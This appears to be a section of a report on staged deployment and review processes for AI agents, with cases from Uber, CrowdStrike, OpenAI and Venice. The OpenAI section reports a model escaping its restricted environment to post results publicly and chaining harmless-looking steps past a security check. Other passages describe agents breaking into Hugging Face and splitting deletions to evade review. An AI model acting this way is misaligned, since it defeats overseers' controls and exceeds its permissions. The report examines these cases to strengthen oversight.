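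Companies often offer a new system to volunteers first, but volunteers tend to differ from other users. Suppose 20% of customers have old, badly documented databases, and the system fails on 5 per 1,000 of their requests but only 1 per 1,000 of everyone else's. The overall failure rate is then 1.8 per 1,000. If only 5% of volunteers have old databases, the rate among volunteers will be 1.2 per 1,000. At a million requests a day, the company would expect 1,200 daily failures and get 1,800. Recruiting more volunteers like these would make the company more confident in its estimate without correcting the error.

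A random sample of customers includes those with old databases in about the right proportion. The company should sample customers rather than single requests, and keep each customer on the same version throughout, so that it can see problems that build up over time.

Random assignment also creates a fair comparison group. If a cloud outage makes requests fail on the day of the launch, customers on the old version will see the same failures, so the company won't blame the new version.

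The drawback of choosing customers at random is that they haven't agreed to take the risk. A company can use volunteers for the first and riskiest step, when it is mainly looking for obvious faults, then choose customers at random once it needs to estimate a failure rate. It can also randomly assign the volunteers to the old or new version, which gives a fair comparison for people like them but not an estimate for everyone else.

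### Uber's automated rollout

In *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019) describe a system at Uber that automates much of this process for changes to its apps. They warn that a feature tested in a couple of cities may still fail elsewhere, so checks must continue during the rollout.

In one example, a new feature goes to 1% of users on the first day, then 5%, 20%, 50% and finally 100%. In the first four stages, a randomly chosen control group of the same size keeps the old version. The system compares the two groups on figures such as successful logins, orders and crashes.

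A monitoring test, a variant of Wald's test, runs continuously. It averages over many possible effect sizes because nobody knows beforehand how much damage a fault would do. If it finds a significant difference, it alerts the developers, and they or the system can turn the feature off.

Many observations come from the same people, and one person's sessions tend to resemble each other. A test that ignored this raised too many false alarms. The corrected test divides users at random into ten groups and recalculates the average ten times, leaving out one group each time. It uses the variation among the ten averages to estimate how uncertain the result is. This kept false alarms below 5%.

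When there is no alarm, the system still has to decide how far to widen. Zhao and colleagues compare three methods:

- A fixed schedule moves to the next stage after a set time.
- A power-based schedule chooses a group just large enough to detect the smallest change that matters, or the change seen so far if that is larger.
- A risk-based schedule exposes as many users as it can while keeping the chance of an unacceptable loss below a limit.

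For the risk-based method, suppose the company accepts at most a 10% chance of losing more than 100 orders. The estimated effect on orders so far is zero, with an uncertainty (standard deviation) of 1 percentage point. There is a 10% chance that the feature reduces orders by 1.28 points or more, so the company can expose about 7,800 users in total (100 ÷ 0.0128). When more data cut the uncertainty to half a point, the limit doubles to about 15,600. The method never goes beyond 50% of users by itself. Moving to everyone requires enough data to detect the smallest change that matters.

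The researchers tried the methods on a week of data from a real feature that had caused no problems, dividing the users at random 200 times. To imitate a faulty feature, they changed one group's results by an average of 5%.

| Schedule | Average hours to reach everyone, sound feature | Average hours to detect a faulty feature | Faulty rollouts that exceeded the loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, slower | 67 | 58 | 12% |
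| Fixed, faster | 63 | 52 | 22% |
| Power-based | 60 | 54 | 14% |
| Risk-based | 52 | 44 | 12% |

All four schedules detected at least 97% of the faulty features and raised false alarms on at most 1.5% of the sound ones. The risk-based method was the fastest with both kinds of feature, partly because it exposed about 18% of users on the second day, while the slower fixed schedule exposed 5%.

However, it exceeded the loss limit as often as the slower fixed schedule on the real data, and twice as often on simulated data (10% against 5%). Zhao and colleagues recommend that companies start with a fixed schedule, which is easier to build and understand and is safe enough for most business uses.

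The system detects faults that worsen an ordinary metric for many people, and it needed roughly 9,000 to 11,000 observations to do so. An agent that destroys a database once in 10,000 requests would do it about once in that time, too rarely for any comparison of averages to detect. The company would need its separate rule about serious events to stop the rollout.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

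The security company CrowdStrike released some kinds of changes in stages, but not all. On July 19, 2024, it sent out an update that crashed millions of Windows computers worldwide (The Hacker News, 2024). According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and reversed it at 05:27. Any computer that ran a recent version of the software and was online during those 78 minutes could receive it.

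New versions of the software went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the July update contained only configuration data, which the software uses to recognise suspicious behaviour. CrowdStrike sent out such updates quickly, without these steps, to keep up with new attacks.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mismatch between the configuration, which could refer to 21 pieces of information, and the software, which supplied only 20. Earlier updates and tests had accepted any value for the 21st, so the software never read it. The July update was the first to require a particular value. An automated validator passed the update because it was built on the assumption that all 21 would be supplied. Customers' computers crashed when they tried to read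 the missing one.

CrowdStrike had relied on a March stress test, the validator, and four earlier updates of the same type that had worked. None of these provided evidence about the 21st value. An agent's clean record can mislead an overseer in the same way if the next version does something the earlier ones never did.

This fault was common and immediately visible, so even a small first group would have revealed it within minutes. Reversing the update protected other computers but didn't repair those that had crashed. The number of Windows systems online didn't return to about 99% of its usual level until July 29.

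CrowdStrike now sends such updates to a small test group first, then to larger and larger groups, pausing after each to collect data. It can reverse an update at any stage, and customers can choose when and where to receive it. This slows protection against new attacks, but an hour of testing on a small group would catch a crash like this one.

AI companies could make the same mistake by widening access to new models in steps but changing the models' instructions, permissions or monitoring everywhere at once. These changes can alter an agent's behaviour too, so they also need to be released in steps, though usually shorter ones.

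### OpenAI's long-running model

In July 2026, OpenAI described what went wrong when a small number of staff used its model built for long tasks. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

In one case, an AI system was told to post its results only on an internal channel. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment, then also published the results on a public site. In another case, the same system got past a security check through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. Controls that judged one action at a time could miss the purpose of the series.

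OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows the entire session and can pause it, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing.

OpenAI then reran a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company rated all the ones they missed as low severity. It restored limited access and, over the next several weeks, saw no further serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

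This is good evidence that limited use can reveal faults that tests miss, but weaker evidence that the repairs worked. OpenAI gives no figures for the rerun, which covered kinds of failure the company already knew about, and the model didn't necessarily try the same things again. One of the "low-severity" actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it did no damage because it timed out. A severity rating should depend on what an action could have done, even if it failed.

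The case also shows that a system with few users can still have large effects. OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but others had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in a public competition credited it. A first step should therefore limit what the system can reach as well as who can use it.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists simulated deployment among the company's methods, along with fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. Simulation can bring some of the variety of real use into testing before anyone relies on the system.

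### OpenAI's reviews between stages

OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. Each review covers the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's November document. If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or postpone the release.

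A new review makes sense at each point because the safeguards change. OpenAI isolates models during research because it doesn't yet trust alignment (a model's tendency to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm by itself. When staff start using a model, much of that isolation is removed, and the model can reach the internet, internal messages, source code and company infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. A clean record in isolation therefore doesn't settle the most important question, which is whether the model will behave safely with that access.

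Before staff get access to a model, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to evade restrictions and how easily a monitor can follow its behaviour. Some of these tests replay records of real coding work. Before public release, OpenAI runs more evaluations and reviews the warnings that monitoring raised during staff use. Outside testers also examine its most capable models.

Some AI capabilities never become available to everyone. OpenAI, for example, offers certain advanced capabilities in cybersecurity and biology only to vetted specialists. This approach suits a system when a small group produces most of the benefits and people outside that group pose most of the danger.

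OpenAI has also made it faster to halt models used in research since the September escape, which took hours to stop. A central control can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no way to stop it. If the central control fails, frontier models used in research also stop producing output.

Outsiders may supply some of the evidence, but the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee that oversees these decisions both belong to the organisation that wants to release the model.

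### Where steps give less protection

Early users can suffer serious harm. If an agent's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a step of 30,000 requests will cause three failures on average. That may be acceptable if the failures are misplaced files, but not if they are destroyed databases. For irreversible acts, the first users should work on copies or have a tested backup. Agents can also cause harm during research, before the first user gets access, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

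Some effects take longer to appear than the rollout schedule allows. An agent might make a small error in customers' accounts that nobody notices until the books close a month later. With a five-day rollout like the one in Uber's example, every customer would have the agent more than three weeks before the first complaint. Each step has to last longer than the delay, unless the company can detect the problem sooner, for example by reconciling a sample of accounts every day.

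Behaviour can also change as the number of agents grows. If 1% of users have an agent, both users will have one in only about 1 in 10,000 pairs (1% of 1%), so problems between agents will be very rare. Agents can slow down a service they share with the control group, and comparing the two groups then hides the damage. The company should simulate heavy use before widening deployment, and monitor the total load as well as the difference between groups.

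Companies sometimes run more agents together in their own research than in their public products. OpenAI, for example, has used larger groups of agents in research than it offers the public, including 10,000 working on one mathematical problem. A company should therefore increase the number of agents gradually in its research as well as in public releases.

A company can't return a model to an earlier step once its weights are public. It can offer the model on its own servers first, but a clean record there shows only how the model behaves with the company's safeguards and monitoring, and people who have the weights can run it without either. Before publishing the weights, the company would have to test the model without its safeguards and after deliberate attempts to retrain it for harmful uses.

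Returning to the old version can also become more expensive over time, even if it remains technically possible. Suppose a fault costs the average user $20. After a week, going back costs each user $5 in repeated work, so the company should do it. After six months, users have rebuilt their work around the new version, and going back costs each user $200. Keeping the faulty version is now cheaper, even if the company would have rejected it at the start had it known about the fault.

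Careful early steps can contribute to premature lock-in if their good results encourage people to commit to a new version too soon. To guard against this, the company can keep the old version running, make sure it can open work created in the new one, and regularly practise switching a few users back. It should continue these precautions until slow faults have had time to appear, even though running two versions is expensive and the old one will seem unnecessary for most of that time.

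## How the process can be gamed, and what limits it

In most of the examples so far, nobody was trying to get a bad proposal through. But a team with a launch date to meet, or an agent rewarded for finishing tasks, may want approval even if the proposal is bad.

### Trying again

The simplest way to game the process is to keep submitting bad proposals until one passes. Three independent reviewers who must all approve will pass 0.8% of bad proposals. If a proposer makes 50 tries, which an agent could do in an afternoon, and each try gets a fresh and independent review, the chance that at least one bad proposal passes is 33% (1 − 0.992⁵⁰).

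Limiting the number of attempts would help, but the same three reviewers refuse 27% of good proposals, so some of those need a second attempt. The table shows the trade-off for the production deletions described earlier.

| Attempts allowed | Bad proposals that eventually pass | Good proposals that eventually pass | Average cost of errors per deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 72.9% | $294 |
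| 2 | 1.6% | 92.7% | $355 |
| 3 | 2.4% | 98.0% | $486 |
| 50 | 33% | Nearly all | About $6,600 |

One attempt is best here. If a wrong refusal cost $5,000 instead of $500, three attempts would be best. These figures apply when nothing changes between attempts. A proposal that comes back with new evidence, such as a repaired backup, deserves another review.

The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, now accepts at most six applications per investigator per calendar year (NIH, 2025). It set this limit after finding that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round, and it expects few people to be affected. A limit per person works for human applicants, but a limit per AI agent would be easy to get around because a company can start a new copy in seconds. The company should instead limit the number of requests to change the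 same thing, such as a particular database.

#### Near-copies and repeated draws

A proposer can also get around a limit by submitting slightly different versions of the same proposal. The United States allocates H-1B visas for skilled workers by lottery. Each employer's registration used to be a separate entry, so a worker with five registrations had five chances. For fiscal year 2024, 408,891 registrations were for people who had more than one, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). The government then began drawing people instead of registrations, and the number fell to 47,314 the next year and 7,828 the year after.

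The new rule probably doesn't explain the whole fall. The National Law Review's *USCIS Data Shows Drop in H-1B Registrations This Year* reports that the immigration agency also credited its fraud investigations. Nepyork's *USCIS Completes H-1B Initial Registration Selection Process for 85,000 Work Visas* reports that the registration fee rose from $10 to $215. That increase applied only from fiscal year 2026, after most of the fall had happened.

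A repeated proposal is harder to recognise than a returning person. For an agent's actions, a company can compare effects instead of wording, so that two commands that delete the same table count as one proposal. If it defines copies too broadly, it will block revised proposals that fix the problem.

If each submission gets a new randomly chosen reviewer, a proposer can keep withdrawing and resubmitting a proposal until it gets a lenient reviewer. Suppose two of ten reviewers are lenient. One random draw has a 20% chance of picking a lenient reviewer, but five draws have a 67% chance of picking at least one. The company should therefore draw once, record the result, and send later versions to the same reviewer. This may leave a good proposal with an unreasonably strict reviewer, so an appeal should add a reviewer rather than replace the original one.

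#### One error budget for all attempts

An overseer can instead let a developer submit any number of versions of an agent while limiting the total chance of ever approving a bad one. To keep that chance below 1%, the overseer can allot half of the 1% to the first version, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third, and so on. In the betting test described earlier, the first version must turn $1 into $200 instead of $100, the second must reach $400 and the third $800. With no failures, this takes 129, 146 and 163 runs, compared with 112 when each version is allowed its own 1% chance of error.

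Adding one independent reviewer at each new attempt has a similar effect. With the reviewers in the table, the chances that a bad proposal passes on successive attempts are 0.8%, 0.16%, 0.032% and so on, which never add up to more than 1%. Good proposals also become less likely to pass on later attempts.

#### A price for each attempt

A fee can discourage bad proposals before anyone reviews them, but the fee needed depends on how much approval is worth. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* gives the example of a company that knows its drug is useless. A trial costs $10 million and has a 5% chance of succeeding by luck. If approval would bring in $100 million, the company expects to lose $5 million and won't run the trial. If approval would bring in $1 billion, it expects to gain $40 million. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) warns that a regulator who ignores this incentive could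 be overrun by low-value submissions.

*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the idea to evidence that arrives gradually. The proposer pays an entry fee, then earns rewards as the evidence reaches milestones, and may stop at any time. The evidence is measured like the winnings in the earlier bet, so a bad proposal has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching 10. The overseer divides each reward by its milestone and makes sure the total is no more than the fee.

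Suppose a developer pays a $30,000 fee. The developer gets limited access, worth $100,000, when the evidence reaches 10, wider access, worth another $1 million, at 100, and full access, worth another $10 million, at 1,000. With a bad system, each step earns the developer at most $10,000 on average, so the developer can't expect to profit after the fee, whenever it stops. This resembles a staged rollout, but the overseer must know what each step is worth to the developer. Honest developers also pay the fee, and some small ones may not be able to afford it. For a team inside a company, the fee could come out of a fixed allowance of reviewers' time.

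### Learning from verdicts

A proposer who learns something from each refusal has a better chance of approval than luck alone would give. Suppose a company tests every version of an agent on the same 200 tasks and reports the score. The developer can make random changes and keep only those that raise the score. The score will rise even if the agent gets no better at real work, because the changes fit the peculiarities of those 200 tasks.

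Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show how large this effect can be in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Analysts usually develop a predictive rule on a training set and check it on a separate holdout set. The researchers generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label, and split them equally between the two sets. They then imitated an analyst who kept only attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a rule.

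No rule can predict random labels correctly more than half the time. Yet this one appeared to be right over 63% of the time on both sets, because the analyst had already used the holdout set to choose the attributes.

#### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed putting a program between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst asks a question, such as how accurate a rule is, and the program compares the answer from the training set with the answer from the holdout set. If they are close, it only confirms the training figure. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it gives a corrected figure with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

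In the experiment, the noise kept the reported accuracy within about four percentage points of the correct 50%. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes really were weakly related to the label, and the analyst could still find a good rule. So the noise hid chance patterns in the holdout set but left the real pattern detectable.

The method has several limits:

- The program can answer a vast number of questions that the analyst gets right, but the number of times it can correct the analyst grows only with about the square of the size of the holdout set.
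- The holdout cases must be independent draws from the same population as the cases that matter.
- Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can protect against an opponent who already knows the true population and asks enough questions.
- The experiments used artificial data and less protective settings than the mathematical proof requires.

The method suits large automated test suites better than a panel judging a few deployments. A score from 200 tasks can easily be wrong by several points even when nobody is gaming it, so adding noise may leave little useful information.

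#### How much to tell a refused proposer

Dwork and colleagues also show that short answers are safe to give because they reveal little. If the answers so far could have taken *h* different forms, the chance of a false result on the next question is at most *h* times what it would be on a fresh test.

A proposer that submits 50 versions of a plan and hears only "refused" after each failure learns nothing that would change its next try, so it could have written all 50 in advance. If each bad version has a 0.8% chance of passing, the chance that any of them passes is at most 40% (50 × 0.8%), even if all 50 face the same test. But if each refusal names one of eight faults, there are 64 (8 × 8) possible histories by the third attempt, and the guaranteed limit on that attempt's chance of passing rises from 0.8% to 51% (64 × 0.8%). The true chance may be much lower, but the overseer can no longer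 rule out a high one.

Honest proposers need to know what to fix. The overseer can explain a refusal in full and then judge the revised version on new cases. At the prices Bhardwaj gives for complex runs, 112 new test runs would cost roughly $560 to $1,680, which is cheap for approving a consequential decision.

### Deadlines and random closing times

A team can also control what reviewers see by timing its submissions. If evidence is due at noon on Friday, the team can send a 300-page report at 11:55 and leave nobody time to answer it.

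Online auctions have the same problem. Roth and Ockenfels (2000), in *Last Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions*, found that bidding was more concentrated at the end on eBay, where auctions ended at a fixed time, than on Amazon, which extended an auction when a late bid arrived.

Another remedy is to end the auction at a random time. *Sudden Termination Auctions* (Füllbrunn and Sadrieh, 2006) tested this with 216 people. Some auctions always had six rounds. Others lasted about as long on average but could end after any round, with a probability that rose from 5% after the first to 100% after the twentieth. When the ending was fixed, experienced bidders typically offered less than 40% of what the item was worth to them until the last round, but when it was random, they came to offer the full value from the first round.

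The random ending made no significant difference to the seller's revenue or to how often the item went to the person who valued it most. This suggests that a random deadline in an approval process may lead people to submit evidence earlier but won't necessarily improve the decision.

Random endings can also favour whoever acts fastest. Brazil's federal government buys many goods through auctions in which suppliers compete to offer the lowest price. After a fixed period, each auction enters a final phase of random length, between one second and 30 minutes. *Auction Length and Prices* (Borges de Oliveira, Fabregas and Fazekas, 2019) examined 112 million bids from 2015 to 2017. Suppliers saved most of their bidding for the random phase, and some apparently used software to undercut rivals by tiny amounts, so that they were likely to be ahead whenever the auction stopped. In some auctions, the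 random phase ended within seconds, while suppliers were still bidding.

Because the length of each auction was random, the researchers could estimate that raising the average length of the random phase would cut prices by about 2.8%, or 540 million reais a year. The state of São Paulo instead extends an auction if a bid arrives in the last three minutes, and requires each new bid to be lower than the bidder's previous one by a minimum amount, usually 0.5%.

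An approval process could combine these ideas by guaranteeing everyone a minimum time, closing at a random moment after that, and reopening if someone raises a serious new objection. Without the guaranteed minimum, an AI system that can write a report in a minute would have a large advantage over a human critic who needs a day.

### Flooding reviewers and splitting decisions

A proposer can overwhelm reviewers without submitting anything obviously bad. In the earlier queueing example, reviewers can handle 10 requests a day and usually receive 8. A team that adds 1.9 trivial requests a day raises the average wait from half a day to ten days. A proposer could also place one dangerous command after 50 harmless ones, when reviewers have stopped reading carefully.

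The company can give each team its own share of reviewers' time, so a team that floods the queue delays only itself. Some reviewers will then sit idle while another team waits. The company also needs a rule that requests don't pass automatically when nobody reviews them in time.

An agent can also split a large action into requests too small to attract attention. If it needs approval to delete more than 10,000 records, it can delete 9,000 at a time. OpenAI's long-running model got past a security check similarly, by taking steps that each looked acceptable. Random audits would probably select at least one of many small deletions, but an auditor who saw only that one might find nothing wrong.

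The remedy is to apply the limit to running totals. The company could add up what all agents delete from the same database within 30 days, and require a full review once the total passes 10,000. Counting each agent separately would let several agents divide the work to stay under the limit. Routine clean-ups will sometimes pass the limit too, and will take up reviewers' time.

### Insiders who choose the reviewer or the moment

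Someone inside the company may be able to get a bad proposal approved by influencing who reviews it, without tricking the reviewers. Suppose eight reviewers each pass 10% of bad proposals and two others each pass 60%. A randomly chosen reviewer passes 20% on average, but a manager who picks the reviewer can raise that to 60%. The manager could also do this by submitting in a week when only the lenient reviewers are at work, or by finding reasons why the strict ones are unavailable.

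To make it harder for a manager to influence who reviews a proposal, the company can draw from everyone qualified and make the proposal wait if the chosen reviewer is away. If the proposal can't wait, the substitute should be the next name in the original draw. The company should record the reason for every substitution, because a manager who can reject enough names can still steer the choice.

### The election of the Doge of Venice

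Venice spent more than five centuries trying to stop insiders from fixing its most important appointment. The Doge, the head of the republic, held office for life. From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, its ruling families chose him by alternating lots and votes. Molinari (2018), in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, sets out the ten rounds:

| Round | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
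| 1 | Lot | 30 members of the Great Council, all aged 30 or over |
| 2 | Lot | 9 of the 30 |
| 3 | Vote, with 7 of 9 approving each person | 40 electors |
| 4 | Lot | 12 of the 40 |
| 5 | Vote, with 9 of 12 approving | 25 electors |
| 6 | Lot | 9 of the 25 |
| 7 | Vote, with 7 of 9 approving | 45 electors |
| 8 | Lot | 11 of the 45 |
| 9 | Vote, with 9 of 11 approving | 41 electors |
| 10 | Vote, with 25 of 41 approving | The Doge |

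No family could have two members in the same group. Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, suspect that the two lots at the start had a practical purpose. Mixing 480 balls properly in an urn, one for each council member in 1268, would have been hard, but mixing 30 would have been easy.

#### What the lots prevented

Nobody could predict who would be among the final 41, so a briber didn't know whom to pay. Bribing voters early didn't guarantee the outcome either. Mowbray and Gollmann derive a formula for the worst case, in which everyone the briber buys votes as a bloc. The table uses this formula to compare the Venetian system with a simple majority vote and with drawing one ballot at random from all those cast.

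| Share of voters in the briber's bloc | Chance of winning, majority vote | Chance, one random ballot | Chance, Venetian system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 20% | 7% |
| 40% | 0% | 40% | 33% |
| 60% | 100% | 60% | 67% |
| 80% | 100% | 80% | 93% |

Under majority rule, a briber just short of half the votes has a strong reason to buy a few more. Molinari argues that such sharp thresholds invite bribery. When the process uses lots, each extra vote improves the odds only a little, and a 90% chance of winning takes about 77% of the voters.

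The drawback is that a bloc of 40%, which would always lose a majority vote, wins a third of the time. This might suit a republic that wanted to give minorities some chance of winning, but it would be dangerous in decisions about whether to release an AI model. Suppose four of ten reviewers are corrupt, the honest ones always refuse a bad proposal, and the company draws three reviewers at random. The bad proposal passes 33% of the time if two approvals are enough, but only 3% of the time if all three must approve. A company that draws its reviewers by lot should therefore also require a high level of agreement.

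The system also encouraged compromise, because two factions had to negotiate when neither had enough votes to control a round. Mowbray and Gollmann calculate that a minority of 138 out of 480 voters had a better than even chance of forcing negotiation at some stage.

#### What the lots did not prevent

The lots did little to open the office to new families. Of the 75 Doges elected this way, 70 came from families that already had a seat on the Great Council in 1297. The lots didn't prevent tactical voting either. In 1423, Francesco Foscari had 17 of the 41 votes in one ballot and 26 in the next. His supporters had allegedly backed a candidate nobody wanted, to persuade others to turn to Foscari, and then switched their own votes to him.

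Many of the rounds may have added little. Mowbray and Gollmann found that each extra pair of rounds changed the odds less than the one before, and that a seven-round version would have produced almost the same results. They suggest the ritual's length helped in another way, by showing everyone that the electors took their duty seriously and would accept the winner. A company can't count on this benefit, since its staff may come to resent a long process that adds no protection.

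It is also hard to tell how much the system contributed to Venice's stability. Genoa, a rival republic, adopted its own elaborate mixture of lots and votes in 1528. Molinari simulated the Genoese system in *Much ado about nothing* and found it too heavily biased to have brought peace among the nobles.

### Making a draw checkable

The weakest point in Venice's election process was the person who drew the lots. At first this was a member of the ruling class, who might cheat. From 1328 it was the first boy an official saw after praying at St Mark's Basilica on election day. But everyone knew when and where that would happen, so a faction could have trained a boy and sent him there at the right moment, as Mowbray and Gollmann point out.

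A company that draws its reviewers in private has the same problem, because outsiders must take its word that the draw was fair. It can let them check by committing to its choices in advance. Suppose it wants to choose one of ten reviewers:

1. The company fixes the text of the proposal and publishes a list of the reviewers, numbered 0 to 9.
2. The company and an outside auditor each choose a long random number. Each publishes only a hash of it, a code that anyone can compute from the number but that can't feasibly be turned back into it.
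3. Once both hashes are public, both sides reveal their numbers. Anyone can recompute the hashes to check that neither side has changed its number.
4. They add the two numbers, and the last digit of the sum picks the reviewer. If one number ends in 7 and the other in 8, the sum ends in 5, so reviewer 5 gets the case.

The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random and kept it secret until both hashes were public. Without the hashes, whoever revealed their number last could choose the reviewer. The numbers must be long because anyone could find a short one by hashing every possibility. The rules should say that the proposal fails if the company refuses to reveal its number, since the company could otherwise cancel any draw it disliked.

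A public source of randomness is simpler. The company could announce that the winning numbers in next Saturday's national lottery will determine the reviewer, and publish the rule for converting the numbers into a choice. It must name the date and the rule beforehand, or it could pick whichever draw gave the reviewer it wanted. The company has to wait for the draw, and for random audits, the draw must also come after the agent has acted.

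Either method proves only that the company chose fairly from its list. If the company has filled the list with lenient reviewers, a fair draw will still pick a lenient one, just as Venice's lots could pick only members of the Great Council.

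## Checking whether overseers' confidence is justified

Even when nobody games the process, overseers can become overconfident. A company can detect this only by recording how confident they were and later comparing that with what happened.

### What to record

Each reviewer's sealed first judgment gives a starting probability that the proposal is good. Reviewers should update this probability after each approval stage, and the overseer should state a final probability along with the decision. "Good" needs a definition that someone can check later, such as "nobody will need these records in the next 90 days".

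Comparing reviewers' confidence with the share of good proposals after each stage shows whether later stages added knowledge or only confidence. Suppose that after the first stage, reviewers are 94% confident on average in the proposals that remain, and 94% of those are good. After the third stage, they are 99% confident, but only 96% of the remaining proposals are good. The later stages removed some bad proposals but raised confidence by more than the evidence justified.

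For AI-generated research work, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests also recording what kind of human review was done, how much AI helped the reviewers, how severe any defects were, and how long they took to find. Time to discovery matters because recent approvals look better than they are. If defects usually take two months to appear, last week's approvals will have an almost perfect record, so the company should wait until the 90 days are over before scoring them. It can score refused proposals only if it tests them on a copy or releases a random sample.

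### Scores and calibration tables

Two common scores measure how well stated probabilities match outcomes. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the proposal was good and 0 if it was bad. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. For both, lower is better, and people get the best average score by stating what they believe.

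Suppose an overseer approves 1,000 proposals with 99% confidence in each, and 40 prove bad. If that confidence were justified, we would expect about 10 to prove bad. The table shows the overseer's scores and what they would have been at other levels of confidence.

| Confidence in every proposal | Brier score for each bad one | Average Brier score | Logarithmic score for each bad one | Average logarithmic score |
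|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 0.92 | 0.0384 | 3.2 | 0.168 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.0393 | 4.6 | 0.194 |
| 99.99% | 1.00 | 0.0400 | 9.2 | 0.369 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.0400 | Infinite | Infinite |

Both average scores are lowest when the overseer states 96% confidence, the true share of good proposals. Stating 99% instead raises the average Brier score by only 2% but the average logarithmic score by 15%. The Brier score for a single case can't exceed 1, so a bad proposal scores almost the same whether the overseer stated 99% or 99.99%. The logarithmic score for a bad proposal rises by 2.3 each time the overseer divides the stated chance of being wrong by ten.

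The logarithmic score is more useful for serious decisions, where small differences in confidence near 100% can matter. For a production deletion, going from 99% to 99.99% confidence cuts the estimated loss from $20,000 to $200, which could decide whether anyone orders another check. But one mistake at 100% confidence makes the average score infinite, so the company shouldn't let people enter 0% or 100%.

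A calibration table shows where the overconfidence lies by grouping proposals according to the stated probability:

| Stated confidence | Proposals | Bad ones expected | Bad ones found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,000 | 10 | 40 |
| 90% | 200 | 20 | 24 |
| 70% | 50 | 15 | 14 |

Luck could easily explain the differences in the lower two rows, but not the one in the first. Until these people improve, the company should read their "99%" as about 96%. Such a table needs many cases, because someone who is wrong 4% of the time has a 36% chance of a perfect record after 25 approvals at 99%.

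Calibration isn't enough. If 40 of 1,000 proposals are bad, a reviewer who says 96% for all of them is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone find the bad ones. Another reviewer might say 99% for 900 proposals and 69% for the other 100, and also be calibrated. The second reviewer has narrowed the search to 100 proposals that contain 31 of the 40 bad ones, and gets better scores (0.030 and 0.112).

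#### Confidence while overseeing a coding agent

People's confidence may be a poor guide to whether they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks didn't detect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions but left the fault unresolved in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

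Seeing their results halfway through didn't measurably improve participants' calibration. The time they spent was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Repairing a fault also takes time, so this difference doesn't prove that slower review catches more faults. Still, a company could record how long reviewers spend and what evidence they open, and recheck confident approvals that took very little time.

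### Seeded cases

Real bad proposals may be too rare to measure how well reviewers catch them. If 1% are bad, a reviewer must judge 10,000 proposals to see 100 bad ones. A company can measure reviewers sooner by placing seeded cases, which are proposals it already knows to be good or bad, among the real ones. It can then count how often reviewers approve the bad seeded cases and refuse the good ones.

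If a reviewer passes 4 of 20 seeded bad proposals, the 95% interval for the true rate at which they pass bad proposals is 8% to 42%. If the reviewer passes 20 of 100, the interval narrows to 13% to 29%. A reviewer who judges 20 proposals a day, one of them a seeded bad one, needs 100 working days to judge 100 seeded proposals. Ten reviewers together need ten days, but their combined results give a rate for the group, not for each reviewer.

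#### Keeping them realistic

Reviewers who recognise a test may try harder. *Blind testing in firearms* warns that openly declared tests may inflate forensic examiners' accuracy for this reason. Suppose reviewers recognise 30% of seeded bad proposals and catch all of those, but only 60% of the rest. The company will measure a catch rate of 72% when the true rate is 60%.

A crime laboratory in Houston works hard to keep its analysts from recognizing test cases. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a separate quality division invents suspects, imitates police packaging and wording, and submits evidence with known answers. Of the 973 cases it submitted from 2015 to 2018, analysts completed 901 and identified 51 as tests.

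Airports find it harder to make realistic test cases. Many use threat image projection, which adds pictures of weapons or bombs to X-ray images of real luggage. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 of these images. They judged 34% to have a visible flaw, such as a threat that seemed to pass through another object, or to show an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

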